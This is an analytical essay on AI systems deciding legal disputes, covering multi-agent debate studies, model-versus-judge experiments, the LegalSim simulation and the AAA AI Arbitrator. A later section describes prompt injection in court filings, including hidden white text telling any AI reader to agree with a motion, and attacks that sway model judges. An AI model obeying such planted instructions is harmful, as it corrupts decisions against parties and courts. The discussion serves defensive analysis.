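Matching the real judgment does not prove that a decision is right. The original judge may have made a mistake, and an appeal court may later have said so. Sentences of 54 and 58 months can both be lawful in the same case. Many of these judgments are also public, so a model may have read some of them in training. LegalWorld offers a partial remedy, because each of its 75,309 disputes has both a first judgment and an appeal judgment. Researchers could check which court the system agreed with in cases where the appeal court changed the result.

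Suppose a court heard the tiler's claim, ruled that a text message was not "written notice" and awarded £4,800, and researchers then turned the judgment into a simulation. The simulation's facts would probably include the customer's text on day 12 complaining of defects worth £1,500.

The simulation would test whether the judge agent identifies the meaning of "written" as a disputed issue, whether the summary carries the date and the amount through to the judgment, and whether the judge agent rules on both the price and the deduction. If the judge agent accepted the text as notice, the simulation would also test whether it subtracts the deduction correctly.

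It would not test whether the text arrived or whether the customer's photographs show £1,500 of defects, because the statement of facts already settles both. It also would not test whether the judge agent can find missing evidence, because its questions could not reveal a message the original judge never saw.

The worse judgment could then get the higher mark. A careful decision for £3,300 would lose marks for its conclusion and its amount, which make up 60 per cent of the total in the civil simulation. A decision for £4,800 that never mentioned the text message could get full marks for conclusion, liability and amount, which would give it eight out of ten even if it got nothing for legal basis or for dealing with every claim. Such a judgment would breach the duty to give reasons.

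A better test would give the agents the contract, the photographs and the full message thread, except for one important message that only one party would have. Researchers could see whether the judge agent asks for it. Several lawyers who did not know the original result could grade the decision, accepting either £3,300 or £4,800 if the reasons dealt properly with the text message and the contract.

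## Whether several agents decide better than one model or a human judge

A simulated trial can be orderly and persuasive without deciding better than the model behind it. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, tested this directly by putting the same 1,250 yes-or-no questions to a team of agents and to a single copy of the same model. They took 250 questions from each of five sets: law school exams, Japanese bar exam questions on the Civil Code, the SARA tax cases, descriptions of clauses in privacy policies, and a logic test from the Chinese civil service exam.

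GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model, answered every question in four ways. The baseline used a single call. In the deliberation set-up, three agents answered separately, read one another's answers, revised their own twice and then voted. In "3-Ply", a miniature trial, one agent argued for "yes", another argued for "no", the first replied, and a judge agent decided. In "Parrots", one agent answered and a second criticised the answer from four standpoints, for example by questioning its definitions or looking for fallacies. The first agent then revised its answer and chose whether to continue, for up to three rounds.

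| Set-up | Model calls | Right when it disagreed with the baseline | Share of mistakes that were a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | – | 82% |
| Deliberation | 9 | 51.9% | 82% |
| 3-Ply | 4 | 47.0% | 66% |
| Parrots | 3 to 7 | 42.6% | 85% |

Steging and colleagues measured the four set-ups by F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true "yes" cases the system found. The average scores were within 1.5 points of one another. Deliberation scored highest on three of the five sets and 3-Ply on the other two, but no team was significantly better overall.

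The teams did give different answers, though. Each disagreed with the baseline on roughly 7.5 to 10 per cent of the questions. With only two possible answers, one side of each disagreement had to be right. If a team disagrees with the baseline on a share d of the questions and is right in a share q of those, its accuracy changes by

d(2q − 1).

The gain from deliberation is at most 0.10 × 0.038, or about 0.4 percentage points, and it requires nine times as many calls. For Parrots, there is a loss of 1.1 to 1.5 points. The teams corrected many of the baseline's mistakes but introduced about as many new ones.

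3-Ply wrongly answered "no" noticeably less often, which Steging and colleagues suggest may be due to its more polarised design. Another possible reason is that the agent arguing for "yes" spoke both first and last. Since the overall score barely changed, 3-Ply must have wrongly answered "yes" more often. In the tiler's £4,800 claim, the tiler would get the extra turn, so a developer should check whether the award changes when the other side speaks last.

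One privacy question resembles the dispute over "written notice". The policy covered any information showing a device's position and gave GPS as an example, and the question was whether this included WiFi location data. The baseline answered no because the clause does not mention WiFi. The 3-Ply judge agent gave the expected answer, yes, on the grounds that the broad definition covers it. The deliberating agents also answered yes, by two votes to one, but one "yes" vote and the "no" vote relied on irrelevant material about phone numbers. Much of the Parrots critic's output was guesswork about how the people who wrote the answer key would have marked the clause.

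Steging and colleagues think teams of agents may suit ambiguous clauses like this one, but they base that on reading a sample of outputs. They did not test larger models because of the cost, and much stronger ones now exist. The questions were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

### Why other experiments found larger effects

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains and losses on 264 Japanese Civil Code questions of the same kind. Each question supplies an article of the Code and asks whether a statement follows from it. Three agents with different expert personas debated the answer. In one version they had to reach a consensus, and in the other they voted after the debate. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

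| Model | Single answer | Vote among three answers, no debate | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

Debate helped the two middle models, did nothing for the strongest and harmed the weakest. Nguyen and colleagues explain that weak agents adopt mistakes because they fail to recognise them, while a strong model makes few mistakes for other agents to correct. This fits the general condition that discussion is useful only if agents correct enough wrong answers to make up for the right answers they abandon.

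The gains for the middle models are probably overstated, because the vote without debate was a weak baseline. It used only three answers, and Nguyen and colleagues set the model's randomness so low that the three were probably almost identical. A fairer comparison would let the answers vary more and give the single model as many calls as the debate used.

Still, the transcripts show that debate can help. Under Article 102 of the Code, nobody can cancel an agent's act because the agent lacked legal capacity, but there is an exception. The single model missed the exception in all three runs and got the question wrong. In the debate, the first AI agent noticed it immediately and the other two agreed. A system deciding the tiler's claim could miss a consumer-law exception in the same way.

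Debate can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Article 357 makes a creditor who holds land as security pay its management costs. One question added "unless the contract provides otherwise", and all three agents correctly answered yes in the first round. In the second, one agent objected that those words were not in the article, and the other two changed their votes. When Nguyen and colleagues tested debates with Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose modestly as they added agents and fell as they added rounds.

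Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, ran a two-round debate with and without a judge model on contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Adding the judge raised accuracy in all three set-ups, each of which used a single model for every role. This is a good reason to include a judge in a debate, but the comparison doesn't show whether a debate with a judge is more accurate than a single model answering alone.

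The gains in MASLegalBench come from extra reading material as much as from discussion. The benchmark has 950 questions from 15 British data-protection cases. A coordinating model searches for relevant passages and then answers. In three of the eight configurations, it searches only the facts, the legal rules or both. In the other five, it can also search notes that agents have written on how the rules apply or on common-sense inferences. Jing and colleagues report that these five took 44 of the 60 best or second-best results, but chance alone would have given them 37 or 38.

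The notes seem to help mainly when the search is poor. When GPT-4o-mini received one passage from a keyword search of the facts and rules, adding the agent for applying the rules raised its accuracy from 66.7 to 70.8 per cent. With five passages from a better search, the same agent lowered it from 83.0 to 82.4 per cent. For four of the five models, the highest score came from search without the extra agents.

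Jing and colleagues also counted a refusal to answer as a mistake, and DeepSeek-v3.1 refused up to 22 per cent of the questions because it rated the material insufficient. Such refusals lower a benchmark score, but an adjudicator with an incomplete file ought to ask for the missing material.

In *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026), a prosecutor agent and a defence lawyer agent each spoke three times before a judge agent predicted whether a young American would be arrested again within three years. The best model in these simulated trials was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best model answering a simple prompt. Always predicting "no" would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. Each simulated trial used about 9,100 tokens, compared with 650 to 800 for a single model reasoning step by step.

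This is a forecast about a person's life from 27 survey answers, and the lawyers had no other evidence, so the result is weak evidence of how debate affects the reading of a contract. Chun and colleagues emphasise other benefits, including a full record of the exchange and F1 scores that varied half as much from model to model. They also found that the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy, and they warn that the transcripts, though plausible, may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. They rule out using the system for real sentencing or parole.

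### Agents that make the same mistakes

The hope behind a panel of agents is that one member's mistake will be outvoted. Suppose three deciders are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent. A majority is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three agents are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so voting removes more than two-thirds of the errors. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as one agent alone. If they are all right or all wrong together on a share s of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority's accuracy is 0.972 − 0.072s. This is 93.6 per cent when s is 0.5 and 90.7 per cent when s is 0.9.

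Copies of one model are close to the bad end of this range. On the privacy questions, Steging and colleagues had agents vote without discussion and got an F1 score of 89.4 with three agents and 89.0 with ten. The gap amounts to about one question in 250, so the seven extra agents made practically no difference. If ten agents were each right 89 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

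Giving copies of one model different personas doesn't give them legal knowledge the model lacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that the agents persistently failed on roughly 17 to 24 per cent of questions. Most of these questions needed legal knowledge that was not in the supplied text, and none of the agents had it because they shared one underlying model. They reached the same wrong conclusion with little argument. Giving the agents a legal database would probably help more than adding a fourth agent.

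Agents built on different companies' models might share fewer mistakes, but neither of these experiments tested such a mixed panel. A drawback of such a panel is that the award could depend on which models were chosen.

### Disagreement as a reason to call a human

Even when a vote doesn't improve the decision, a split vote may show that the case is hard. Nguyen and colleagues found that for mid-range models, unanimous votes were right about 70 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the votes were split, and those were right 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They suggest sending split decisions to human experts and automating the unanimous ones.

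Sending split decisions to a human is sensible, but accepting unanimous ones without review is not safe at these error rates. In 100 cases, the agents would split on 25 and get 13 of them wrong. They would agree on the other 75 and get 22 or 23 wrong. A human who corrected every mistake in the split cases would raise overall accuracy from 64.5 to 77.5 per cent, but most of the errors would still go unreviewed.

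Better models make fewer errors, but comparing their answers still misses the errors they share. In the privacy test, the deliberating agents and the baseline disagreed on 15 of the 250 questions, and the baseline was wrong on 11 of those, so it would be very useful for a reviewer to check the disagreements. However, the F1 score implies that the two systems also agreed on a wrong answer about 20 times.

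In the tiler's case, every agent might take "written" to mean a letter. The vote would be unanimous, and the system would award £4,800 without referring the case to a person. It would be safer to refer any case whose result depends on a disputed word, even if the agents agree on what the word means.

### The same case before models and judges

None of these experiments included a human judge. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared language models with judges by giving the models cases that other researchers had already put to US federal judges. They tested single models, so their results do not show how a team of agents would compare with a judge.

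*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) reports the original version of the first experiment. Thirty-two judges each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case adapted from a real one. Four versions of the case varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy is legally irrelevant to such an appeal. The judges responded to sympathy rather than to the precedent, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect.

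In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, it was strongly affected by the precedent and not by the defendant's character. Law students had decided the same way. Posner and Saran then tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a "formalist" judge, meaning one that applies the legal rule and ignores everything else.

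The second experiment concerned a car accident. In the original version, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to follow Wyoming's fixed rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow South Dakota's more flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

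Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. According to the 2021 working paper, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages. In a summary published on a legal blog (Lutzi 2023, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*), they add that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, and that those given the flexible standard tended to decide as if the fixed rule applied.

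In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every run, under both the rule and the standard. Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

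A perfect score is impressive, but it covers only variations on one narrow question. The comparison is also uneven, because repeated runs of GPT-5 should vary less than the answers of 61 different judges, even if GPT-5 is no better at law. The two experiments also gave different results on whether sympathy sways judges. It did in the war-crimes case, where each version had only about eight judges, but Klerman and Spamann found no such effect among 61. The evidence that judges neglect the law is therefore more consistent than the evidence that sympathy sways them.

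### Whether strict rule-following is a virtue

The damages cap illustrates the case for applying rules strictly. A judge who ignores the cap is generous to the injured person at the expense of a defendant who was entitled to rely on it. If outcomes depend on the rule rather than the judge's sympathy, both sides can predict them and settle without a trial.

Posner is less impressed. Law students also apply rules rigidly, so he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. A newspaper commentary excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' departures from the law show either their fallibility or their "superior wisdom".

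Posner also attributes the models' formalism to the published opinions they learn from. In those opinions, judges justify their decisions by citing rules, even when other considerations influenced them, so the models learn what he calls the "official story" of judging. On this account, a model's formalism reflects what judges write and is no sign of unusual discipline. Posner adds that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, which is a serious problem where the law requires reasons. His own account of judges suggests that they have a milder form of the same problem.

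Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a mistake. *Silicon Formalism* treats a departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives. The experimenters had also decided in advance which facts were legally irrelevant, which is often the hardest part of deciding a real dispute.

Suppose the tiler's customer complained by signed letter on day 15 because the tiler had asked for a few more days to let the grout dry. A strict reading of the contract gives the tiler £4,800. But many legal systems would stop the tiler from relying on a delay that the tiler had caused, so a decision that ignored the request would be wrong in law. If the customer was late because of a family illness instead, that may deserve sympathy, but it probably doesn't change what the contract says. A good adjudicator has to tell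 these two cases apart, and the experiments do not test whether a model can.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Consistency is the strongest point in the models' favour. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. This consistency benefits defendants, whose sentences should not depend on which judge hears the case. It does not show that the models' sentences were right. The cases had no agreed correct sentence, so the study measured accuracy against the judges' average.

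Language models that answer well-defined questions consistently may not be as consistent when interpreting the ordinary meaning of a word, as the tiler's case requires. *Prompting from the bench* (2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". He asked about "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline, though the answer did not decide the case. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) reject this use of language models and argue that they are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

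Debate can also make results less repeatable. Nguyen and colleagues ran their methods three times, and in seven of eight comparisons the debating agents' average scores varied more between runs than those of a single model answering directly. For Qwen3 32B, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points to 2.6 with consensus debate. Three runs are few, but a party who lost would have reason to ask whether another run would have produced a different decision.

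The choice of model may also matter, because two models could each be consistent and still give opposite advice on a disputed question. Rizner points out in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that language models now advise businesses, consumers and lawyers on whether to perform a contract or break it, a question legal theorists have long disagreed about. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contract commits a person only to perform or pay damages, while the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking one wrongs the other party in a way that damages alone cannot put right.

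By choosing a model, an arbitration service could therefore be choosing an answer to a disputed legal question before any claim arrives. If the service then updates its model, the tiler might lose in March and a neighbour with the same contract might win in April. The parties should at least know which model the service uses and when that model changes.

A single model also concentrates the risk of error. Suppose 1,000 claims depend on the same clause, and one judge in five would misread it. If many judges share the claims, about 200 people get the wrong result, and the conflicting decisions give the losers grounds to appeal. If one model decides all the claims and has a one-in-five chance of misreading the clause, the expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number will be close to either zero or 1,000. If it is close to 1,000, no conflicting decisions will reveal the mistake.

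## LegalSim, agents that learn to exploit procedure

If one model decides thousands of similar claims, a litigant who notices its mistakes can exploit them. The court simulations built for accuracy do not test for this, because they only measure whether a decision matches a real one. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) studies a related danger, in which agents compete under fixed procedural rules and look for ways to wear the other side down without breaking those rules.

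### Thirteen moves and a rulebook

The simulation reduces a lawsuit to 13 kinds of move, such as requesting documents, filing a motion (a request for a ruling) and offering to settle. A conventional program, the rules engine, checks each move against a file of procedural rules and updates both sides' fees and "burden" (the work the case has imposed on them). Some moves temporarily block others; for example, a bankruptcy filing stops motions and document requests for 60 steps.

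The judge rules at random according to set tendencies. It is not a language model and does not read arguments. The permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 and a sanction tendency of 0.25, while the strict judge has a grant rate of 0.35 and a sanction tendency of 0.70.

Badhe compared four policies, or ways of choosing the next move. The win rates below count a settlement as half a win.

| Policy | How it chooses | Win rate | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant |
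|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | A small neural network learns from rewards over 300 practice games | 74% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Tactic chooser | A learning program picks a tactic, such as delay, and GPT-4o picks a move to suit it | 57% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | The model proposes each move | 43% | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Fixed rules | A hand-written program | 25% | 40.0 | 8.3 |

The exploit score is

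C = 0.35f + 0.25b + 0.25s + 0.15r

where f is the opponent's fees divided by the agent's own, b is the opponent's burden divided by one plus the agent's own, s rises when an agent with a weak case makes settlement offers, and r penalises an agent that incurs sanctions. Badhe flags any game with a score of at least 0.6. That threshold is too low to mean much. If both sides spend the same amount and each has a burden of 10, the first two terms alone give 0.35 + 0.23 = 0.58, so one settlement offer could push an evenly matched case over the line.

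The least successful policies got the highest exploit scores, probably because the formula divides by the agent's own fees, which makes the score very large when an agent spends almost nothing. So in this simulation, policies that applied heavier pressure did not win more often.

The trained network's lead is also doubtful. It had practised only against the fixed rules, and when every policy played every other, the fixed rules were the only opponent it had an advantage over. Badhe's overall ratings put the network and the fixed rules in a tie for last. Those ratings also deserve little weight, since their formula implies that the tactic chooser should win nearly every game.

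### Which exploits appeared

In one recorded game, an agent repeatedly requested documents and made settlement offers in between. The requests raised the opponent's costs, but each was small enough to avoid sanctions. Other agents used procedural delays to strain the opponent's schedule.

Badhe describes such strategies as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them, but the set-up strongly encouraged them. The trained network's reward gave 0.20 points for each unit of burden added to the opponent and deducted only 0.01 for each unit of its own cost. The tactic chooser's menu included delaying and burdening the opponent, and GPT-4o's prompt gave a bankruptcy filing as a good example of a delaying move. The simulation therefore supports only the conclusion that agents rewarded for burdening an opponent can find lawful ways to do it.

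LegalSim's results do not support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation. The average score was 24.6 at the lowest sanction setting and 25.7 at the highest, with wide margins of error.

Badhe also acknowledges that nobody has compared the results with real court records. Some of the exploits would not work in an English small claim, because each side normally sends only the documents it relies on. A company could instead learn about the decider.

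### What a repeat filer can learn

LegalSim's agents receive the judge's tendencies as numbers. A real litigant has to estimate those tendencies from case results, which favours whoever has the most cases. For example, a debt buyer (a company that buys unpaid debts cheaply and collects them) may bring thousands of claims that differ only in the name and the amount.

Suppose a debt buyer has 4,000 defended claims before the same automated decider, and uses one wording in half of them and another in the rest. If it wins about a share p of the n claims in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

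√(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 2,000, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so a real difference of four points would probably be detectable. Using the better wording in all of the next 4,000 claims would win about 80 more of them than continuing to use each wording in half, worth £120,000 at £1,500 each. The wording that wins more often need not be more accurate or legally sounder. A defendant with one case sees only one outcome and learns almost nothing from it.

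Only a company that files a very large number of claims could run this experiment in court. If defendants contest about 14 per cent of claims, as they did in England and Wales in late 2025, the company would have to file about 28,600 claims to get 4,000 defended ones. But if the decider runs on a publicly available model, the company could test its drafts privately at little cost. Lawyers who often appear in court also learn human judges' habits, though a company's claims are usually spread among judges who differ.

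The nearest evidence of such behaviour concerns how law firms choose cases. In PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026), Ashley Fetyko, a lawyer who defends insurers, says that American plaintiffs' firms use AI to find the cases most likely to produce very large verdicts. Fetyko is describing opposing firms, and the account does not show that anyone is testing an automated judge for weaknesses.

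### Arguments tuned to persuade a model

Language-model judges respond to the quality of advocacy. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 configurations of model judges on 15 appeal cases that had divided human judges. Four models, three of which also served as judges, acted as advocates, and each judge received one argument for each side, written by different advocates. If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of cases.

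Some of this is proper, because a judge should respond to a better argument, and these cases had no agreed answer. Advocates did slightly better when they could see the arguments from the real case, so legal content had some effect. The effect of order is harder to defend. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments reversed the result in 11 per cent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 per cent for the small GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

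The models differed more when they heard only one side. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide without arguments, then gave it the same facts with an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7 to 11 per cent of trials, depending on its reasoning budget, while Qwen3-32B did so in 81 to 93 per cent. A weak model would therefore be a poor choice for deciding claims in which the defendant has not replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the argument well when the prompt left out its earlier decision, but changed that decision in 55 to 66 per cent of trials when the prompt included it. An arbitration service that lets one party object to a draft award should test for this.

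Wording can also affect a model when it should be irrelevant. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had 14 models mark mathematical solutions that contained deliberate errors, with and without added persuasive sentences. Appeals to pity usually failed. Appeals to the marker's past judgments worked best, and in the largest reported case they raised GPT-3.5's average mark from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, or 8 per cent. GPT-4o was the most resistant, though its marks still rose by up to 4.2 per cent. Prompts designed to counter the persuasion only partly reduced its effect. These models are old and the effects small, but a company with thousands of claims could profit from a small, consistent bias.

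### Commands hidden in court papers

A language model receives both its instructions and the parties' documents as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Deliberately placing such a sentence in a document is called prompt injection.

404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, hid an instruction in tiny white text in a July 2026 filing. It directed any AI model reading the filing to agree with it. Someone at the court noticed the extra white space. Judge Walter Spader Jr. said that the court did not use AI to process documents, but punished the attempt anyway by requiring Elliott to file on paper. He reasoned that the other side must be able to reply to anything meant to influence a decision. Elliott called the hidden text an audit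 of the court's systems.

In one informal test of this crude attempt, 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT rejected the motion and, when asked, said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it.

Some Brazilian courts use AI to process filings. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas punished lawyers for hidden instructions in a filing, which Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the country's first public precedent of its kind. In a later case in Bahia, the court's AI tool, Galileu, detected the hidden text, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Both cases became public because the attempts were caught, so they don't show how often other attempts succeed.

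Laboratory tests suggest that determined attackers can do much better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one attack, which searches for text that sways model judges, succeeded up to 73.8 per cent of the time. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that results vary greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions, so a service has to test its own system.

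### Cheaper drafting and the number of claims

Cheap drafting also helps people who sue only once. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that people without lawyers brought 16.8 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term average of 11 per cent. The growth was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents.

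*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by about three points a year. These plaintiffs went from bringing an average of 4,152 cases per quarter to 6,423, but cases brought by lawyers fell slightly, so total filings rose by only 2.9 per cent.

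The timing is consistent with AI being a cause but does not prove it, since neither dataset records who used a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson also checked the complaints for signs of AI drafting. Complaints with these signs cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. AI may have produced worse complaints or helped people with weaker cases to file.

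Courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. According to TechSpot, Shah and Levy found that by 2025 the docket entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days were 158 per cent above the earlier average. These figures cover federal lawsuits, where companies normally need a lawyer, so they are weak evidence about debt buyers or small claims. Cheaper drafting could plausibly matter more in small claims because the forms are simpler and the sums lower.

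### Defences and their limits

In June 2026, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, issued guidance on hidden commands in filings. The council's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) recommends treating every filing as untrusted data. Before the model receives a filing, a separate program should extract the text a person would normally see, set aside and preserve anything hidden or suspicious, and label the rest as evidence. The court should record the discovery in the case file so that the parties can respond to it.

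This separation works best against hidden text. It does not protect against a visible argument tailored to the model, because the model has to read the parties' arguments to decide the case. A label also does not guarantee that the model will treat a passage only as evidence. The CNJ adds that output filters can block confidential data or forbidden phrases, but may miss a summary that a hidden command has distorted if it still looks impartial.

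Another defence is to vary the model. Suppose a service assigns each claim at random to one of four models, and a debt buyer's preferred wording gains four points with one of them and nothing with the others. The average gain falls to one point, and detecting it takes 16 times as many claims. But if each award names the model that decided it, as seems fair to the parties, the debt buyer can sort its results by model and needs only four times as many. With random assignment, the tiler's result may also depend on which model gets the case. Running every file through several models, and in both orders, avoids this and identifies unstable cases for a person to decide, but it will still miss any bias the models share.

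The CNJ recommends recording the versions of the model and its instructions, the passages used and the output, which makes later investigation possible. An arbitration service could also group its results by claimant and look for a company whose win rate rises after it changes its standard wording. If the service published those results, advisers to one-time defendants could learn some of what the company knows.

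Someone also has to check the decisions themselves. If manipulation has affected a share m of them and a person reviews n chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one affected decision is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

When m is 1 per cent, 100 reviews give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one problem, and 300 give a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that the reviewer would recognise the problem, which is unlikely if the reviewer reads only the model's summary. The CNJ warns that human review can become a formality when volumes are high. A better audit would have the reviewer decide the case from the original papers before seeing the model's answer.

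The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales about hidden "white text" and tells them always to read the underlying documents. Doing that in every small claim would use up much of the time that automation saves. Random audits would take far less time, but they protect future parties better than present ones. If manipulation cost the tiler's customer £1,500 and the case was not audited, the customer would still need a way to have a person review it.

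## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts decisions that a person must review before they become binding. The association is a non-profit founded in 1926 that has administered more than eight million cases. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced that the service opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, between two parties who both agree to use it. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) calls this the first time a major arbitration body has used AI to generate awards. The service now also takes other documents-only commercial disputes.

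### How the association built it

The association worked with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey (2025), the association's lawyers and dispute specialists annotated more than a thousand past construction cases, recording the arguments, evidence and decisions. The developers also studied how arbitrators break down a claim and assess evidence, and wrote those methods into prompts and agents. They use the annotated cases to measure and improve the system's performance.

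The American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* describes the AI Arbitrator as a multi-agent system that combines the parties' pleadings, the issues, the evidence and the law. It resembles MetaGPT's production line more than a simulated court, because each step produces a document for the next and the real parties supply the arguments.

*All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), a feature for The Verge, reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models, which learned from a vast amount of general text before the association adapted them. The claim in the association's leaflet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), that the system learned from the association's own awards, "not generic legal text", is therefore only partly right. Mayer Brown puts the number of construction awards used at more than 1,500. It is unclear how much these awards were used to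 train the model itself and how much to supply instructions and examples. Instructions would be much easier for an outsider to inspect than habits the model picked up in training. Either way, the system learns to decide cases as the association's arbitrators have, including any mistakes they made.

Construction lawyers tested the system during 2025. One of them, Pipkin, writes in *From Skeptic to Steward* that the developers acted on the testers' comments week after week, and that this turned scepticism into trust. Pipkin, who now sits on the panel that reviews the system's drafts, gives no figures for how often those drafts were wrong.

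### From filing to award

Suppose the tiler works in the United States, the price is $4,800, the defects are worth $1,500 and the customer owns a café. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the tiler describes the dispute online, states the amount, uploads the arbitration agreement and pays $2,500. The café owner has ten business days to agree to the process. If the owner refuses, the tiler gets the fee back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it.

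If the owner agrees, the tiler files a statement with exhibits and any legal authority, the owner answers, and the tiler may reply. Each has ten business days. The AI Arbitrator then selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might raise doubts about their impartiality. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI Arbitrator picks another.

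The rules and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, which lists 17 arbitrators for the service, divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What the AI writes | What the parties may do | What the human arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and law | Confirm or correct them | – |
| Case summary | An account of the case, the positions and key issues, and a timeline | Comment on it | Reads it with the comments |
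| Key issues | A summary and then an analysis of each issue | Nothing, because they do not see the analysis | Edits the issues and comments on the analysis |
| Award | A draft with brief reasons | Nothing, because they do not see the draft | Approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs |
| After the award | – | Ask for corrections within ten business days | Corrects clerical, typing and arithmetical errors only |

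If the first summary recorded that the owner "complained about defects" but left out the text message of day 12, the owner could correct it. Both sides could also check that the list of issues included the meaning of "written". The AI would then analyse whether a text message counts as written, and only the arbitrator would see that analysis.

The association's descriptions of who decides do not quite match. The association says on its *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page that the AI Arbitrator "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. Both statements can be true, but the rules give a party a better idea of what it is agreeing to, because they show that the human arbitrator starts from a proposed winner and sum.

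### What procedure the parties get

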